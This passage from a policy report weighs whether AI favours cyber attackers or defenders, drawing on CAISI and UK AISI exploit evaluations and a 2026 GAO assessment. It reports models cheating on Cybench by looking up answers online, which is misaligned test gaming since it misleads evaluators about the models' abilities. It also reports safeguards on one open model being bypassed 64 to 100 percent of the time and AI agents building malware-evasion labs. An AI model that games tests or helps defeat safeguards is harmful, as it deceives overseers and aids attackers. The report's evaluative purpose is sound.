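CISA still had an acting director that month. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, described an internal memo in which Andersen told senior staff to consider the agency's new priorities, which included partnerships, in every decision. Cybersecurity Dive had reported in August that the administration had "hollowed out" CISA, ended an important means of collaboration and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, so some of the work on partnerships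 would restore what the agency used to have.

The staff cuts make it harder for the administration to rely on speed. Software can merge duplicate reports without more employees, but a utility's worried operators may need to talk to someone who knows their equipment. Although CISA can set a three-day deadline with a small staff, helping a hundred agencies meet it takes more people. Private owners, whom the deadline doesn't bind, may need even more help.

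### Fast orders, slower repairs

If defenders win by moving faster, the government has done well at the steps it controls directly. It issued a patching directive in eight days and opened a clearinghouse in six weeks. Commerce took far longer just to propose its reporting rule under Biden's AI order.

The slow steps are mostly elsewhere. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to produce a fix after the August report, and many system owners may never install it. More money for maintainers might have produced a fix before August, since the foundation blamed the earlier stalling partly on having few developers with the right knowledge. Replacing unsupported systems would help owners whose versions of PHP no longer get patches. Cairncross recognized the need to replace them, but neither Gold Eagle nor the directive pays private owners to do so.

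A faster clearinghouse could add to the problem in the short run by sending a small utility more urgent patches than its technicians can install. The clearinghouse would have to be strict about what it calls urgent, as CISA was in its directive. Moussouris similarly advised the government not to "boil the ocean", because one organization can handle only a fraction of the important software.

CISA has begun to plan for cases where patching comes too late. According to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, the agency issued guidance in early December on defending against intrusions by AI agents and called for faster containment. Containment means cutting an intruder off from the rest of the network, which limits the damage even if the flaw is still unpatched. It has to happen quickly, but a small utility may have nobody on duty at night to do it.

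## What federal analysts measured: threat assessments, model tests and the 2026 GAO report

A three-day patching deadline makes sense only if attackers move that fast, and early access to AI models is worth arranging only if the models can break into computer systems. Both points were mostly taken for granted in the documents that set these policies. Evidence on them comes from the intelligence agencies, a testing center in the Commerce Department, and Congress's auditors.

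### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an annual survey of the dangers that American intelligence agencies see. It released the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* on March 18, 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee that day with the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

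The intelligence agencies' threat assessment gave AI more prominence than before, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which called AI "a major subtheme". The assessment covers AI in combat and economic competition but does not cover disinformation. The National Interest (2026) gave its analysis of the cyber landscape a strong grade but criticized it for hedging on the specific cyber operations adversaries were then conducting.

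That hedging limits what the assessment can show about whether AI helps attackers or defenders, because readers can't tell how much AI contributed to actual operations without details of them. AI's new prominence in the assessment is not a judgment about cyber attacks in particular, since an army's use of AI in combat would also make it more prominent. Mandiant's investigators, writing about 2025, did not think AI was the direct cause of that year's breaches. Both views can be right, because intelligence analysts warn about future threats while incident responders count past attacks.

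A threat assessment is also one-sided because its purpose is to describe what adversaries may do to the United States, not to compare that with what AI does for American defenders or hackers. The 2026 edition appeared just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so it couldn't cover the jump in AI's ability to write exploits that changed federal policy that spring.

### Testing what a model can do

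CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, produces more exact evidence. Its job includes leading the government's unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, while the NSA runs the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. By late October 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The cyber tests below appear under the old name.

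CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only some are public. The assessments of individual models that NIST lists for 2026 all cover Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. American models appear mainly for comparison. The published evaluations are therefore better evidence of how far Chinese developers trail American ones than of whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

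Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8. CAISI judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in cyber and six in general ability. Epoch AI later estimated the opposite pattern, with open models further behind in cyber than in general ability. The two organizations used different tests and looked at different models, and their disagreement is a reason not to plan around a lag stated to the nearest month.

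UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on two kinds of task for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23 and updated on August 12.

The first was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 vulnerabilities found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The tester tells the model about a flaw, and the model tries to climb a ladder toward a working exploit. It has to reach the faulty code, make the program crash, read and write memory at will, take over the order in which the program executes its instructions, and finally run commands of its own choosing. (DARPA's contest asked only for the crash.)

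The second was the simulated company network that AISI also used to estimate how far open models trail.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | GLM-5.2: 24% |
| Flaws for which the model got its own commands to run | 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Average point reached in the network attack | step 17 of 32 | GLM-5.2: step 11; most capable US models: step 28.5 |
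| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | Two most capable models: 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The second row matters most to browser users. A model that completes only the earlier stages can still score respectably without ever producing something that takes over a victim's computer. In July, this was true of Kimi K3 but not of the strongest models.

Ten attempts at a network, however, are too few to estimate Kimi K3's true success rate precisely. It succeeded once, but a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would still have about a 15 percent chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. The average number of steps is probably the better guide, and it also puts the model well behind.

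CAISI combines results like these into a single scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 and solves it about 91 percent of the time. If the first model succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the second would succeed about 53 percent of the time. A large gap on the scale can mean a small practical difference on easy tasks and a large one on hard tasks. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others' because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

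The zero in the table also soon became outdated for open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared. On September 17, CAISI published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues reported. They found that it could build complete exploits by itself.

CAISI has tended to publish its assessments after the models are released. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came 22 days after release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came after 34 days. It was faster with Kimi K3, publishing a week after release and four days before the developer's deadline for putting the weights online. Nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are online, so an assessment is mainly useful for telling defenders what to prepare for. Organizations typically need 43 days to install a patch, and a delay of three to five weeks takes up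 much of that time.

### What the scores leave out

The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account gets less help than the American scores suggest, unless they get around the safeguards. Kimi K3's score is closer to what an attacker actually gets, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The gap between closed and open models is therefore narrower for an ordinary criminal than for a government tester, and might even reverse.

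The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one, as UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers deliberately left a path to the end. The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access.

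Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate, so a score from an undefended network can't stand in for a rate of successful attacks. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 percent chance that someone would notice and remove the intruder, a model that made no technical mistakes would finish only about 19 percent of its attacks. At 2 percent per step, it would finish about 52 percent. These rates are hypothetical, and real detection depends heavily on what the intruder does.

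Some scores are too high because the model cheated. When CAISI searched the records of its earlier tests, it found that models had looked up walkthroughs and answers to hacking challenges online. In Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, NIST identified three instances of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. It found none by the other models it checked, so the problem there was limited, but it would have raised OpenAI's scores relative to the others. Public tests can also leak into training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on new problems of the same kind.

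A more basic gap is that these tests measure only an attacker's task. To compare the two sides, CAISI could ask the same models to patch the same 41 browser flaws, then have people check whether the patches were correct. If a model exploited 20 of the flaws and correctly repaired 35, that would be some evidence that its skills favor defenders. DARPA measured repair in this way, but with older models and no attackers. Even the combined test would not measure whether people install the patches.

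Measuring what a model does alone may also be the wrong approach for some purposes. A hospital needs to know how much AI helps its own technicians and how much it helps the people attacking it. Researchers call this help uplift. In December 2026, NIST was accepting comments, due by February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring uplift. The first test from the center's partnership with Scale also concerns uplift, but in chemistry. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and Fenkell said the government chose the subject. An equivalent for cybersecurity would need to test amateur attackers and overworked defenders, each with and without the model.

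In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### The GAO report of November 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, released a technology assessment titled *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. It covers how AI has helped attackers and defenders, what makes it hard for defenders to use, and what policymakers could do.

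GAO's analysts reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They drew on a broader range of sources than Treasury did in 2024, when most of the interviewees worked in or for finance. But this approach mainly collects what others have observed or believe, so interviewing more experts won't correct any mistaken impression they share of how often AI-assisted attacks succeed.

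GAO found that AI lets attackers "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks". It helps them write convincing phishing messages, make deepfakes, and carry out attacks faster, more precisely and on a larger scale. GAO also identified an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with little human help. Its description of the attacks as "traditional" is close to Cairncross's view that AI has mostly exposed old problems.

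Defenders have used some kinds of AI for decades, and GAO found that generative AI has widened what they can do. They can adapt network scans to newly known vulnerabilities, search source code for flaws, and quickly review large amounts of network information. GAO's summary does not quantify these gains.

GAO cites two incidents from industry reporting to illustrate how AI can help attackers. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly got into devices with passwords stolen in past incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone.

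The attack, as GAO described it, required neither a new vulnerability nor an exploit. AI helped an unskilled person reach more machines, which were already poorly protected. CAISI's exploit tests would have revealed little about this danger, since a model could fail all 41 browser tasks and still help someone try old passwords on thousands of machines. Better passwords and a second login check, neither of which requires AI, would have stopped the attack as described.

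In the other incident, from June 2026, an attacker built a laboratory for making malware harder to detect. Several AI agents searched security research for new attack techniques, matched them to cybersecurity frameworks, tried them against different security products in test environments, and reported the results. Participants in the 2019 federal workshop had described a similar way of learning to get past a security product. The idea appeared in GAO's list of examples seven years later, though other attackers may have used it sooner.

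The laboratory is the more worrying case for owners who do everything right. An attacker who can buy a security product can test malware against it in private as often as necessary, and the product's customers find out only when the finished malware arrives. A security company can test its own product the same way and find the weaknesses first, but it then has to get the improved version to every customer.

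Both examples are attacks, and GAO's summary has no comparable examples of AI stopping an intruder. Such cases would be harder to find because companies rarely publish reports on break-ins they prevented. Readers who count incidents will therefore tend to overestimate how much of AI's benefit goes to attackers. Defenders' successes do sometimes become public, as the PHP patches did in October.

GAO lists many difficulties for defenders, and experts linked most of them to generative AI. They include poor or private data, technical problems in how the models work, outdated frameworks, cost, a shortage of skills, and trouble fitting the tools into existing systems. The tools are also "difficult to test", according to GAO, and can give attackers more targets. Several experts complained of fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

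GAO found "no widely accepted evaluation criteria for assessing offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI", a difficulty that affects the whole debate over offense and defense. CAISI can report that a model reached step 17, and a security company can report that its product caught 95 percent of some set of attacks, but there is no agreed way to compare the two results.

GAO says in its subtitle that AI technologies "can magnify cyberattacks and enhance cyber defense", but it does not judge in its summary whether attackers or defenders gain more. Withholding that judgment seems right, given the missing criteria.

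In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, which advise the government but aren't a federal agency, reached the same finding about missing frameworks. They were more willing to forecast. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, they expect higher risk in the near term and think the advantage could shift to defenders later if AI allows continuous defense instead of occasional checks. That resembles Treasury's view in 2024 that attackers would be ahead "at least initially". The forecast is still expert judgment, and neither body gave a date for the shift.

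### A menu of 16 options

GAO offers 16 policy options as a menu for legislators, agencies, standards bodies and companies. These seven bear most directly on the balance:

| Option | How it bears on attackers and defenders |
|---|---|
| Improve the application of fundamental cybersecurity practices | Would have blocked the February attack |
| Improve cyber threat information sharing | One organization's discovery can protect others |
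| Expand AI testing environments | Defenders can learn whether a tool works before they depend on it |
| Evaluate AI cybersecurity products for the value they add | Discourages spending on tools with little benefit, which CISA's pilot found in some cases |
| Require human authorization for consequential actions that AI initiates | Prevents some harmful shutdowns but slows the response |
| Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions | Rule-based tools or manual procedures take over if the AI fails |
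| Restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it | Limits accidents but delays adoption |

Seven of the 16 options, including the last four in the table, concern how defenders govern their own AI tools. Attackers won't seek authorization or wait for certification before using theirs. An option like this helps defenders only if the accidents it prevents would have done more harm than the intrusions it lets through. The balance will differ between an office and a power grid. The 2019 workshop left the same trade-off unresolved.

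Certification also requires a standard for what counts as good enough, and GAO found that no widely accepted one exists for generative AI. If agencies adopted the restriction before developing the criteria, defenders could wait a long time for permission to use tools similar to those attackers already have, so the testing environments would need to be in place first.

### The data that would settle it

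Whether AI helps attackers or defenders depends on what happens to the people who own computers, so model scores can't settle the question. The most useful figures would be how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, how long owners take to install the patch, and how much organizations of different sizes lose. These figures would have to cover several years and use the same definitions throughout.

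Size matters because an average can hide opposite changes. In this invented example, AI speeds up attackers everywhere, but only large organizations use it to patch faster:

| Organizations | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, before AI | day 10 | day 30 | 20 days |
| Large, with AI | day 2 | day 5 | 3 days |
| Small, before AI | day 10 | day 60 | 50 days |
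| Small, with AI | day 2 | day 60 | 58 days |

If half of all organizations are large, the average window falls from 35 days to 30.5, and AI seems to have helped defenders. If only a tenth are large, the same underlying facts give an average that rises from 47 days to 52.5, and AI seems to have helped attackers. Weighting organizations by the money they lost or the number of patients they treat might give a third answer.

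This is one reason to take seriously the conclusion of Lohn's review that cyber conflict is "too multifaceted for a single answer". He lists 44 ways AI may affect the balance or character of cyber conflict, some of which help attackers and some defenders. Good data would probably support several answers, for example that large banks are safer than before but rural hospitals are not.

No federal agency appears to publish all three kinds of figures. The best public numbers on exploitation and patching come from Mandiant and Verizon, which sell security services and draw on different samples. A deputy health secretary gave the 491-day average for health care at an award ceremony. The $20.8 billion in cybercrime losses that the White House cited for 2025 is a total for consumers, so it doesn't show what a small utility loses compared with a large one. Federal agencies do have some of the data.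 For example, CISA keeps the list of flaws that attackers are already using, and it has counted the urgent and less urgent flaws at one large agency.

Even complete figures would not establish whether AI caused a change. Patching slowed over a year in Verizon's data, for example, but AI may have had little to do with it. The cleanest way to isolate AI's effect would be to compare similar organizations, some of which get the tools now and others a year later. The pilot that gives state and local governments access to OpenAI's technology could do this if more of them apply than it can take at once. It could choose the first group by lottery and admit the rest a year later. The lottery would make the two groups comparable.

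CISA is in the best position to start the series on patching. It could publish how long federal agencies took to fix the most urgent flaws before and after its directive's final deadline in December 2026, broken down by agency size. The government would then have at least one of the three series, though only for its own machines.
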